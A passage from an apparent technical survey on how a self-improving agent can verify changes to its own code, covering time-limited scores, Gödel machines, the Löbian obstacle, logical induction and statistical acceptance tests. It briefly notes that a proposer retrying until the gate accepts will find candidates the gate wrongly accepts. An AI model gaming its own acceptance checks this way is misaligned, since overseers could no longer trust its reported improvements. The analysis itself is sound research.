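3. Run the candidate for at most T steps, and return it if its score is higher than the incumbent's.
4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3, and report "none" after B candidates.

This searcher always halts, and it returns a candidate only if its J_T is higher than the incumbent's. If the proposer produces all B candidates in time and at least one has a higher J_T, the searcher finds one. With a limit of a million steps and 100 candidates, the tests take at most 101 million steps, plus the time to produce the candidates. The limits can be constants, or the searcher can calculate them from the code of the incumbent and the proposer, as long as that calculation always finishes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same restriction, and its proof that a self-improving system can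 exist holds only for a finite simulation limit.

Under the time limit, the self-referential candidate q scores 0. It has to run the gate to get the gate's decision, and the gate runs q for up to T steps as part of its test. The gate therefore takes more than T steps, and q can't output anything before the limit, so rejecting it is correct. If q could keep running, it would eventually reach the rejection and output 1. That makes it a real improvement under the original score J, so the gate still misses improvements in J even though its decisions about J_T are always correct.

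Any gate that is always correct needs roughly as much time as the limit it enforces, T steps, on some candidates. If a gate always evaluated J_T correctly in far fewer steps, q would have time to run it and do the opposite of what it predicted.

### Accepted changes that lower the true score

Even a gate that is perfect for the time-limited score can make the agent worse over several rounds, as in the earlier example with ten tasks. A version with six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, shows how. The true score J counts the tasks a program eventually solves, while J_T counts those it solves within a limit of 1,000 steps. The original program solves all six tasks but waits 1,001 steps before giving each answer.

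| Program | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

The gate had already counted each lost task as a failure because the answer came after the limit. It therefore measures a gain and no loss, and accepts all three changes. None of these programs refers to the gate, and the proposer doesn't have to be trying to deceive it.

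With a larger limit of 2,000 steps, the gate would score the four programs 6, 5, 4 and 3, and would reject every change. Moser and colleagues suggest saving time with a short limit in most rounds and re-evaluating occasionally with a larger one. In this example, re-evaluating after the third change would show that the agent solves three tasks, down from six. The agent could then go back to the original program if it had kept a copy. Re-evaluating after every change would limit the loss to one task.

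A program that idled for 2,001 steps before each answer could lose tasks in the same way under the larger limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of re-evaluations.

The fall matters only if the user would wait for an answer past the gate's time limit. If an answer is useless after 1,000 steps, J_T is the right score and the last program is the best of the four.

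### How often a gate has to fail

Theorems 1 and 2 are worst-case results. They show that every gate misjudges at least one candidate, but a gate could still be right about every candidate that a particular proposer offers. Moser and colleagues say their results don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted kinds of candidate. A gate could accept only changes written in a language simple enough that the gate can always work out their effect on the score. Alternatively, it could accept only changes that come with a proof, which would keep it sound but make it miss some real improvements.

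The hard cases can be very rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe a fast method that decides, for nearly all programs of a common type, whether the program halts. These programs run on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Here the tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. The share of programs with n internal states that the method can decide approaches 100% as n grows.

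The method works because a randomly chosen program is equally likely to move left or right each time it enters a new state. Its position on the tape therefore follows a random walk and eventually goes past the left end, which stops the computation. Nearly all large programs go past the left end before they repeat a state, so the method only has to run each program for n steps.

This does little to help a self-improving agent, because nearly all of these programs are useless. The proof also fails if the tape has no left end. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, point out that the answer depends on the programming language, since it is easy to imagine one in which most programs halt or run forever for trivial reasons. They also study "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed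 number of bits longer than in any other language. In these languages, the share of programs up to a given length that halt does not converge as the length increases.

An agent's gate needs a low error rate on the candidates the agent's proposer generates, which are not a random sample of programs. A proposer that keeps generating candidates until the gate accepts one will tend to find candidates that the gate wrongly accepts.

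Restricting the candidates can remove the problem completely, but the restriction may have to be severe. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asks when an algorithm can check whether a machine takes at most T(n) steps on every input of length n. For machines with several tapes, no algorithm can do this for every machine if T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n.

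The proof uses a machine that, on an input of length n, runs some other program for n + 1 steps. If that program hasn't halted by then, the machine stops, and if it has, the machine loops forever. The machine keeps to the limit on every input if and only if the other program never halts. If the other program halts after a million steps, the machine will pass every test on inputs shorter than 999,999 symbols.

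Gajser shows that an algorithm can check whether a single-tape machine always stays within a time limit of Cn + D, where n is the input length and C and D are whole numbers. A gate could therefore verify whether any single-tape candidate meets such a limit. But single-tape machines this fast can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory. They can't, for example, check whether an input consists of some number of ones followed by the same number of twos.

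### When the score is an average over tasks

Averaging over tasks doesn't make improvement easier to recognise if programs can run without limit. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) studies the expected outcome of programs that toss coins, counting a run that never ends as 0. A program can use the tosses to choose a task, so the paper's results also apply to averages over tasks.

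Kaminski and Katoen prove that an algorithm can find lower bounds as close to the average as we like by running the program for longer on more sequences of tosses. No algorithm can do the same for upper bounds in general, because an unfinished run might still succeed. A gate needs a close upper bound on the incumbent's average, and getting one is the main obstacle. The gate can keep collecting the candidate's successes, but it can't in general rule out that the incumbent would eventually succeed on the same tasks.

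With infinitely many tasks, the problem is harder than the halting problem. A device that could tell whether any given program halts on a given input would be enough to build a perfect gate for the single-task score in Theorem 1. Now suppose a program chooses one of infinitely many inputs, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, runs another program on that input, and outputs 1 if the other program halts. Its average score is 1 exactly if the other program halts on every input. Using the device to check the inputs one by one would never finish, and the theorems of Kaminski and Katoen imply that there is no general way around this.

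Discounting reward by running time makes improvements much easier to check if the gate can ignore very small gains. Under the discounted reward described earlier, a correct answer after t steps is worth e^(−t/τ). The earlier candidate, which runs a program a and then outputs 1, scores more than 0 exactly if a halts, so deciding whether it beats an incumbent with a score of 0 by any amount still requires solving the halting problem. But if τ is 100 steps, an answer that hasn't arrived after 461 steps is worth less than 0.01, so a gate that can miss gains below 0.01 can stop the test there.

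The same approach works for averages if the gate can calculate the task distribution D and the utility lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 at a known rate as running time increases. The gate can then ignore very rare tasks and very long runs and calculate each program's score to any desired precision. Suppose it calculates both scores to within 0.01 and accepts the candidate if its calculated score exceeds the current program's by more than 0.02. Every candidate it accepts is then a real improvement, and it accepts every candidate that is better by more than 0.04. Theorem 1 rules out a perfect gate for scores that ignore time, but when slow answers lose their value, a gate can be sound and miss only small gains.

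Moser and colleagues give conditions under which a gate can compare average scores exactly, even for an agent that interacts with an environment:

- The agent has a finite number of possible actions and receives one of a finite number of possible observations at each step.
- The interaction ends after a fixed number of steps.
- The agent has limited computing time at each step, and takes a default action if it exceeds the limit.
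- A program can calculate the probability of each observation, given everything that has happened so far, as an exact fraction.
- A program can also calculate the reward for each complete history as an exact fraction.

The gate can then follow every possible history to its end, multiply each reward by the probability of its history, and add up the results. The searcher in Theorem 3 also uses this score. If the probabilities or rewards could be arbitrary real numbers, the gate might calculate more and more digits of two scores without ever determining whether they were equal. It would have to require a minimum margin, as in the example with discounted reward.

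A score may be computable but still take too long to calculate. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10^20 histories, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,200 years. In practice, a gate has to test a random sample of histories or tasks, with some risk that the sample is misleading.

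## Accepting a change only with a proof

A single proof can cover every possible history without following each one, so a gate that relies on proofs avoids both the exhaustive calculation and the risk of a misleading sample. The best-known design of this kind, the Gödel machine, searches for a proof that a change to its own program would raise its expected utility, and makes the change only if it finds one.

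### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine has a lifetime of T steps and performs one elementary operation per step. Its memory contains its whole program p, which initially has two parts. The *initial solver* reads inputs from the environment and chooses outputs. It can be any existing method, including a poor one. The *proof searcher* runs alongside it and looks for useful changes to p, including to the searcher itself.

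A proof has to start from axioms, the statements it may take for granted. Schmidhuber gives the machine axioms of several kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each operation changes the memory.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each operation and the value of certain inputs, such as a penalty when a robot hits an obstacle.
- Environment axioms limit how the environment can respond to the machine's outputs.
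- Initial-state axioms describe what the memory contains at the start, including p.
- Utility axioms define the goal.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

The machine can hold a description of its own program for the same reason that a program can print its own code.

The searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, instead of going through proofs one at a time as Hutter's algorithm does. This helps because a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. A proof technique can add an axiom to the current proof or apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines. It can't add an invalid line, so the machine never has to check a finished proof separately. A proof technique can also turn the current contents of part of memory into a theorem, which lets a proof use what the machine has observed. This has no effect if reading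 the memory would change its contents.

A proof technique can also write a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. When the last line of the proof is the *target theorem* for switchprog, the machine changes the bit *switchbit* from 0 to 1 and runs switchprog. Switchprog may then rewrite any part of p, which the machine cannot rewrite in any other way.

### The target theorem

Let s be the state of the machine's memory and Env the state of the environment. The utility of being in this situation at time t is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

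u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E_μ is the expected value when the environment follows the probability distribution μ. The target theorem compares two versions of the same situation at a time t₁, which lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

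In words, the machine's expected reward from now on is higher if it switches to the candidate at t₁ than if it keeps its current program and continues searching.

A machine that keeps its current program can still replace it later. Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns one point per task. Its current program takes 10,000 steps per task, and the candidate takes 5,000 and needs 1,000 steps to install. If the machine could never change again, it would earn 100 points with the current program and 199 with the candidate. But if the searcher would find a program that takes only 1,000 steps per task after another 100,000 steps, keeping the current program until then would earn 10 points before the discovery and 900 after it, or 910 in total.

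A candidate that deletes the searcher would earn only 199 points, so its target theorem is false. If the candidate keeps the searcher and delays it only by the 1,000 steps of installation, the machine earns 20 points before the discovery and 899 after it. The total is 919, so the target theorem is true. If installation took 50,000 steps, the total would be 870, and the machine would do better to wait.

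A proof has to put an upper limit on the value of continuing the search, even though what the search will find is unknown. Schmidhuber expects small changes to be easier to prove useful than complete rewrites. His example is an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It may be able to prove that it should set off now, before working out the details of the route.

Schmidhuber also gives a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which allows any change that provably makes things no worse. Under either version, the machine can replace its axioms, its searcher or even its utility function. The proof must show that the replacement is better according to the current utility function, so the machine can't adopt a new one just because it gives large rewards for nothing.

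### In what sense the change is optimal

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* applies to any utility function that can be written in the machine's formal language. If the axioms are consistent (they don't lead to a contradiction), every change the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different candidate later.

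The argument is short:

1. At t₁ the machine can either run the candidate or continue.
2. If it continues, its searcher may find other candidates, and the machine will switch to any that it can prove useful. The expected utility of continuing already includes all these later switches and the time they take to find.
3. The machine has proved that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing.
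4. Switching now is therefore better than waiting for any of the alternatives.

Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum, a program that is better than its near neighbours but worse than something further away. But the theorem is close to a restatement of the target theorem, and "optimal" describes the decision to switch now instead of searching longer, so the new program may still be far from the best one. In the example with a million steps left, there might be a program that takes ten steps per task, but if the searcher would need two million steps to find it, it adds nothing to the value of continuing the search. Two machines with the same goal and axioms can also make different changes, both "globally optimal", because their searchers try proof techniques in a different order.

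For its conclusion to be true of the real world, the theorem needs axioms that are true, at least in everything they imply about the two options. Consistency isn't enough because, as with the warehouse's certificate, consistent axioms can be false, and a valid proof from them could lead the machine to install a slower program.

### Average performance and the environment

Because u is an expected value, this guarantee is about average performance. If the machine's tasks are independent draws from a distribution D, its expected future reward is roughly the number of tasks it still has time for times its average score per task. Unlike the average score J, u also accounts for actions that change which tasks come later and for the time the machine spends searching and switching. A designer can choose a different utility function, such as one that depends on the worst case.

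To prove anything about an expected value, the machine needs axioms about μ. Schmidhuber allows μ to be unknown as long as it belongs to a known set M. This set could contain a single, completely predictable environment, every distribution that a program can compute, or something in between, such as environments in which the current input reveals everything relevant about the current state.

If the axioms give only the set M, a proof has to hold for every distribution in it. For the warehouse, M could contain every source of lists in which at most one list in 100 has more than 2,000 inversions. Insertion sort then averages at most 7,975 comparisons per list, while merge sort takes 10,000, so switching to insertion sort saves at least two million comparisons on average over the remaining 1,000 lists. If M also contains a source that sends every list in reverse order, no proof that covers all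 of M can justify the switch.

The axioms can instead give each distribution in M a weight, so that the expected value averages over all of them. If the reversed source gets a weight of 0.1% and the others share the rest, the limit on insertion sort's average rises to about 8,470 comparisons, and the proof still works. With a weight of 1%, the limit is about 12,900, and this proof fails. Schmidhuber suggests his Speed Prior as one possible set of weights. It gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. The choice of weights largely determines which changes the machine can prove useful, and the machine's reasoning cannot show that the weights are right.

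### Improvements that have no proof

Some improvements have no proof, even when the axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show this for the case where a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The proofs in any fixed formal system are *computably enumerable*, meaning a program that runs forever can list them all, but the set of true improvements is not computably enumerable.

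To see why, take any program a. Let the incumbent be "run a, then output 1", and let the candidate output 1 immediately. The candidate is an improvement exactly when a never halts. If every improvement of this kind had a proof, we could find out whether a halts by running it while listing all proofs. Eventually either a would halt or a proof that the candidate is better would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some of these improvements have no proof.

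Infinitely many improvements must lack a proof. If a gate missed only finitely many, we could add those to its list and make the list complete, which is impossible. Stronger axioms let a gate accept more improvements, but the same argument applies to the stronger system.

Every missing proof concerns the incumbent. A record of the candidate's run can prove that the candidate succeeds, but, as with average scores, there may be no proof that the incumbent never succeeds.

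Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, but he doubts that results about infinitely many cases matter much to a machine with a limited lifetime. His doubt is reasonable, because a machine with a known lifetime and a fully known environment could in principle calculate which program does better. The practical limit is how long that calculation takes.

He also argues that if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". That is harder to accept, because people constantly adopt programs based on tests. Schmidhuber's own earlier success-story algorithm did something similar. It measured how fast reward came in after each self-modification and undid those not followed by a lasting increase.

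### What the search for a proof costs

The initial proof searcher applies Levin's universal search to proof techniques, giving each technique w a share of the time proportional to its probability P(w). If technique w produces the required proof in f steps, the search takes at most f/P(w) steps, up to a small constant factor.

With 64 possible instructions, a technique of ten instructions has a probability of 64^(−10), or about 10^(−18). If it runs for 1,000 steps, the searcher needs about 10^21 steps to find the proof, which at a billion steps per second takes more than 30,000 years. Methods such as OOPS can reuse successful proof techniques in later searches, but they don't help with the first search. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

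The target theorem compares only what happens after t₁, so it doesn't account for the computing time the search has already used. Suppose the searcher uses half of a machine's computing time for the first 900,000 of its million steps, then finds a change that doubles the machine's speed. Adopting the change is correct at that point. But if the solver could otherwise have used all the computing time, it has lost 450,000 steps of work to the search, and the change can't make up for them in the remaining 100,000 steps. A Gödel machine can therefore make only proved improvements and still accumulate less reward over its lifetime than a machine that never searched.

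In principle the machine can correct this by proving that it should spend less time searching. Schmidhuber lists changes to the division of time among the simplest improvements the machine might make. In an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever forever, it might delete its searcher. But it needs a proof to do either, and until it finds one, it keeps spending the original share of its time on the search.

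### Trusting a successor that also relies on proofs

So far the machine has been able to analyse the candidate's behaviour. If the candidate itself acts on proofs, the machine has to judge it before knowing which proofs it will find. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares) discusses this problem for successors far more intelligent than the agent that approves them. The agent can't predict what its successor will do, so it needs some general reason to expect the successor's choices to be good. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists the need to reason about oneself among the basic obstacles for any agent that is part of the world it acts on.

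Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. They called these *tiling* agents, after the repeating pattern, and found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, blocks the most natural way to build them. This problem is now called the *Löbian obstacle*.

Suppose that agent A acts only when its proof system S proves that the action is good. A considers replacing itself with B, which uses the same rule and the same system. A might reason as follows:

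1. B will take an action only if S proves that the action is good. A can establish this by reading B's code.
2. If S proves that an action is good, then the action is good.
3. Therefore whatever B does will be good, and A can safely replace itself with B.

Under its own rule, A needs a proof in S that the replacement is good, so it can't just assume the second premise. S has to prove that premise about itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed when a system can do this. For any statement φ, if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S already proves φ.

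The proof uses a statement that refers to itself, much like the candidate that does the opposite of what a gate predicts. Let ψ be the statement "if S proves ψ, then φ is true", and suppose that S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true".

1. If S proves ψ, then S proves "if S proves ψ, then φ is true", since that is what ψ states.
2. If S proves ψ, then S can also prove that it does, by checking the proof. Together with step 1, this means that S proves φ.
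3. By assumption, φ is then true. S can carry out all of this reasoning, so it has proved that if S proves ψ, then φ is true. That is ψ itself.
4. Since S has now proved ψ, it can apply this result and prove φ.

So S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself. If S could prove this implication for "this action is good" for every possible action, it would prove that every action is good, including bad ones. If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that S can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

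A can still approve B when it can work out B's actions and prove that each one is good, but needing to do so defeats much of the purpose of building a better successor. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't easily avoid the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

### A button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, restate the obstacle in terms of expected utility. Their agent has a *fallback*, a default action for each situation, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action a only if it comes with a proof that

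expected utility of a ≥ expected utility of the fallback action

Fallenstein and Soares then let a be a rewrite that installs a new agent of the same design. The proof needs three facts: the rewrite installs the new agent, the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and the new agent will do at least as well as its own fallback. The current agent may be able to establish the first two from what it knows about the environment. It can't establish the third just by noting that the new agent will depart from its fallback only when it has a proof that this is no worse. To reason this way, it would have to assume that the new agent's proofs are true, and Löb's theorem rules this out when both agents use the same proof system.

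Adding the missing trust as an axiom can lead an agent to postpone its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an example they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting is acceptable. The agent waits, and since every later step is identical, it never presses the button.

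An agent that uses ZFC, the ordinary axioms of set theory, can't make this argument. It can't prove that its future self's proofs are true, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. The same obstacle prevents good rewrites, so any solution has to remove it without allowing the mistake of waiting.

### What the obstacle means for the Gödel machine

In this framework, Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. When the machine evaluates a switch to another Gödel machine with the same proof system, it can't prove that system consistent, so it can't rely on the successor's later changes being improvements.

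The same problem affects the other side of the target theorem, the value of continuing. If the machine's system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so continuing might lead the machine to "prove" the target theorem for any program, which by luck could be the best one possible. The machine can't prove that its system is consistent, so it can't rule this out, and therefore can't prove that a candidate is strictly better than continuing. Weakening the target theorem to ≥ doesn't obviously help, since the candidate would still have to match the best possible program.

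As Schmidhuber claims, a proof of the target theorem would automatically show that the change is good for all later changes that depend on it, but the Löbian obstacle often prevents the machine from finding such a proof. The global optimality theorem is still true, but it applies to fewer changes than it seems to.

The machine can justify some changes without assuming that the new program's proofs are true. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the axioms state that pressing the lever gives the highest possible reward at every step. The machine can therefore prove that no program can earn more than one that starts pressing now, and this new program doesn't use proofs. A change that makes the program do exactly the same things sooner may also be provable, if acting sooner is never worse. The machine can then compare the two programs step by step without deciding whether the proofs either of them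 finds are true.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is for each successor to use a weaker proof system than the agent that approves it. Let S₀ be ZFC, let S₁ be ZFC with the added axiom that whatever ZFC proves is true, let S₂ be S₁ with the same axiom about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₇ can approve a successor that uses S₆, which can approve one that uses S₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way. A Gödel machine could use the same method, but Fallenstein and Soares consider it undesirable for a self-improving system to keep weakening its own reasoning.

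An earlier result by Fallenstein removes the limit on the number of rewrites. It gives an infinite sequence of proof systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems of the form "for every number n, this holds", where a computer can check each case. An example is "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world up to time n". The claim that someone will eventually press a button doesn't have this form, because checking up to any particular time can't show that it is false.

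Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise reward, provided that later rewards count for less and that the agent can calculate every reward and discount as an exact fraction. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward after t steps has a weight of 1/2^t. Everything after step 10 can then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. The claim that a new plan is at least as good as the fallback has the required form because it can be split into finite calculations, one for each step. Each calculation checks that the new plan's reward up to that step, plus the most it could still earn, is at least the fallback's reward up to that step. The method doesn't cover goals that can't be written this way, or environments whose expected rewards the agent can't compute exactly.

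Another approach replaces proof with probability. Schmidhuber says that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine should work with statements that are true with some probability, and that this avoids certain consistency problems. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, was still subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

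Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents do approve similar successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to his observation in *Understanding Trust* and sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Such an agent can approve a successor because it expects good results from it, without proving that every choice the successor makes will be good, so its approval is only as reliable as its probabilities.

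### Logical induction

An agent that uses probabilities in place of proofs needs sensible probabilities for mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved or disproved, including claims about programs. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide them, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, however hard the proof is to find. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method for assigning such probabilities, called *logical induction*.

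The method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover settles a few more statements, and the prices change. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

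Suppose shares in "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" stay at 30 cents for digits that nobody has calculated yet. A strategy that sells one share for each digit receives 30 cents per share and, if about one digit in ten is a 7, pays out an average of 10 cents. Its profits can grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices can't stay at 30 cents. If no efficient strategy can predict the digits better than chance, the prices have to approach 10 cents, even though nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s.

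A gate could use such prices to judge a candidate. If the candidate has beaten the incumbent on 90% of the tasks settled so far, and no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the exceptions, the price of "the candidate beats the incumbent on task n" will approach 90 cents. With similar estimates of the sizes of the gains and losses, the gate could accept the candidate without a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute a logical inductor and that the inductor has a form of self-trust. Roughly, given only that its future price for a statement will be above 90 cents, its present price for the statement will be about 90 cents or more. This can largely replace the premise that Löb's theorem blocks, because the agent can rely on its future conclusions before it knows the reasons for them. The inductor also comes to assign a probability near 1 to the statement that no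 proof below a given length derives a contradiction from its theorem prover's axioms, even if that length grows very quickly from day to day. Gödel's theorem allows this, since a high probability isn't a proof and the statement covers only proofs of limited length.

In exchange, the agent loses any guarantee that applies on a particular day. The prices become reliable in the long run, but the theorems set no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. A gate could accept a candidate at a price of 90 cents and be badly wrong about it, even with a valid logical inductor. Self-trust also covers only the agent's beliefs, so to approve a successor, the agent needs further assumptions about how the successor will turn its beliefs into actions.

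## Accepting a change on statistical evidence

Unlike logical induction, a statistical test can limit the probability that a particular decision is wrong, but only if the agent can draw test tasks from the same distribution as its future tasks. Researchers built tests of this kind in the early 1990s for planning programs that often became slower as they learned.

### Learned rules that slow a program down

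A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. It often wastes time on choices that don't lead to the goal. In *explanation-based learning*, the planner analyses a problem it has just solved, works out why some choice failed, and writes a general rule for avoiding that choice. From then on, it must keep checking whether the rule applies.

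Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, pointed out that a learned rule helps only if it saves more time than it takes to check. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, showed that learned rules can fail this condition in practice, a difficulty that became known as the *utility problem*. Suppose a planner makes 500 decisions per problem and checks a rule at each one. If each check takes 0.02 seconds, the checks add 10 seconds per problem. If the rule saves 30 seconds on one problem in five, it saves only 6 seconds per problem on average, so the planner becomes 4 seconds slower per problem even though the rule's advice is always correct.

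PRODIGY, the planner in these studies, had a learning component that kept a running total of the time each rule saved. It estimated the saving from a single problem, added that amount whenever the rule applied, and subtracted the measured time spent checking the rule. If the total became negative, it dropped the rule. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) reports that this method could still make the planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning. The one problem may not be typical, and the totals ignore how rules affect each other. If two rules steer the planner away from the same dead end, the second adds only checking time, but the method counts the saving for both.

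Oren Etzioni proposed judging rules by their form. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990), he argued that PRODIGY's learning depends on finding *nonrecursive* explanations, which never explain one case of a concept by another case of the same concept. If every rule with such an explanation were useful, a gate could accept rules without testing them or knowing the task distribution. But when Gratch and DeJong built a version of PRODIGY that adopted only nonrecursive rules, without testing them, it did worse than every other system they compared on all three of their sets of planning problems. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones. Etzioni's own program, which generated its rules differently, had done better on one of these sets.

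### Testing a rule before adopting it

Gratch and DeJong's program, COMPOSER, adopts a rule only after gathering evidence from randomly drawn problems. Solving each problem again for every candidate rule would take too long, so COMPOSER has the planner check the candidate rules without following them. After each problem, it goes through the record of the search, adds up the time spent on paths that a rule would have cut off, and subtracts the time spent checking that rule. One run gives an estimate for every candidate, and the candidates can't interfere with each other. This works only for rules that remove options. A rule that recommends an option could send the planner down a path it never explored, and the record doesn't show how long that path would take.

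Let X̄ be a rule's average saving over n problems and V the standard deviation of the savings, with a small correction. COMPOSER decides about the rule as soon as n is above 3 and

|X̄| > a × V / √n

where a is about 1.64 for 90% confidence. It discards the rule if X̄ is negative. If X̄ is positive, the rule is eligible, and COMPOSER adopts the eligible rule with the highest average saving. A rule that saves 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, needs about 68 problems. After adopting a rule, COMPOSER throws away its statistics on the other candidates, because their value depends on which rules the planner already has.

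The criterion comes from a 1969 paper by the statistician A. Nádas, and its error rate only approximately matches the one the user asks for. That rate also applies to each rule separately, so the chance of accepting a bad rule is higher when many candidates are tested and the first to pass is accepted, although Gratch and DeJong say this hasn't been significant in their experience. COMPOSER stops when it runs out of training problems, with no guarantee about how good the final planner is.

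*A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem* (Greiner and Jurisica, 1992) describes a stricter method called PALO ("probably approximately locally optimal"). Finding the best program is intractable for most interesting sets of programs, even if the agent knows the task distribution, so PALO makes one change at a time, using test problems to decide whether each is an improvement. It stops when the test results show with high confidence that no single change on its list would raise the score by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final program is within ε of a local optimum.

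A local optimum may still be a poor program. If two rules help only when used together, and the list contains only single rules, PALO can stop without finding either. Greiner's overview, *Learning Effective Performance Systems*, describes a fuller version of PALO from 1996 and several uses outside planning. In one, a robot learns which landmarks to look for, so that it doesn't waste time on ones it can't see.

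Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with their own version of PALO, which adopts a rule once its total saving over n problems exceeds

R × √( 2n × ln( Cπ²s² / (3δ) ) )

Here R is the most the rule could save on one problem, C is the number of candidate rules, and s is one more than the number of rules already adopted. With R = 15, C = 30 and δ = 0.1, the values used for one set of problems, PALO would adopt its first rule after 100 problems only if the rule's average saving were above 5.6, more than a third of the largest possible. A rule with an average saving of 1 would need about 3,100 problems.

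Gratch and DeJong trained each system on 100 problems from each set and tested it on 100 new ones, repeating this eight times with different problems. COMPOSER did better than every other learning method on all three sets. On one set it adopted no rules, and no rule seemed to help there. PALO adopted no rules within 100 problems. With far more problems, PALO produced a faster planner than COMPOSER on one set, because it picks the rule with the highest average saving, while COMPOSER also favours rules whose savings vary little.

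### A test for any pair of programs

COMPOSER's shortcut depends on how planning rules work. For other changes, the gate can run the incumbent p and the candidate q on the same n tasks, drawn independently from the task distribution. Let X_i be q's utility minus p's on task i. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, each X_i lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is μ = J(q) − J(p). Using the same tasks for both programs prevents either from getting an easier set.

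Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the sample average X̄ is much higher than μ. For any positive number c, the expected value of e^(c(X−μ)) is at most e^(c²/2) when X lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying over n independent tasks and applying Markov's inequality gives

Pr[ X̄ − μ ≥ r ] ≤ e^(−cnr) × e^(nc²/2)

The right-hand side is smallest when c = r, so

Pr[ X̄ − μ ≥ r ] ≤ e^(−nr²/2)

Setting this limit equal to δ gives the confidence radius r = √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). The gate accepts the candidate if X̄ is greater than r. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has μ ≤ 0, so it passes with probability at most δ. For an error probability of 5% and a radius of 0.05, the gate needs 2 × ln(20)/0.05², or about 2,400 tasks. Halving the radius takes four times as many tasks, but reducing the error probability to 0.5% at the same radius takes only about 4,200.

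The 5% limit applies only to wrong acceptances, and wrong rejections can be much more common. With 2,400 tasks, a candidate whose true advantage is exactly 0.05 passes only about half the time. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this test, which shows that about 9,600 tasks are enough for such a candidate to pass 95% of the time.

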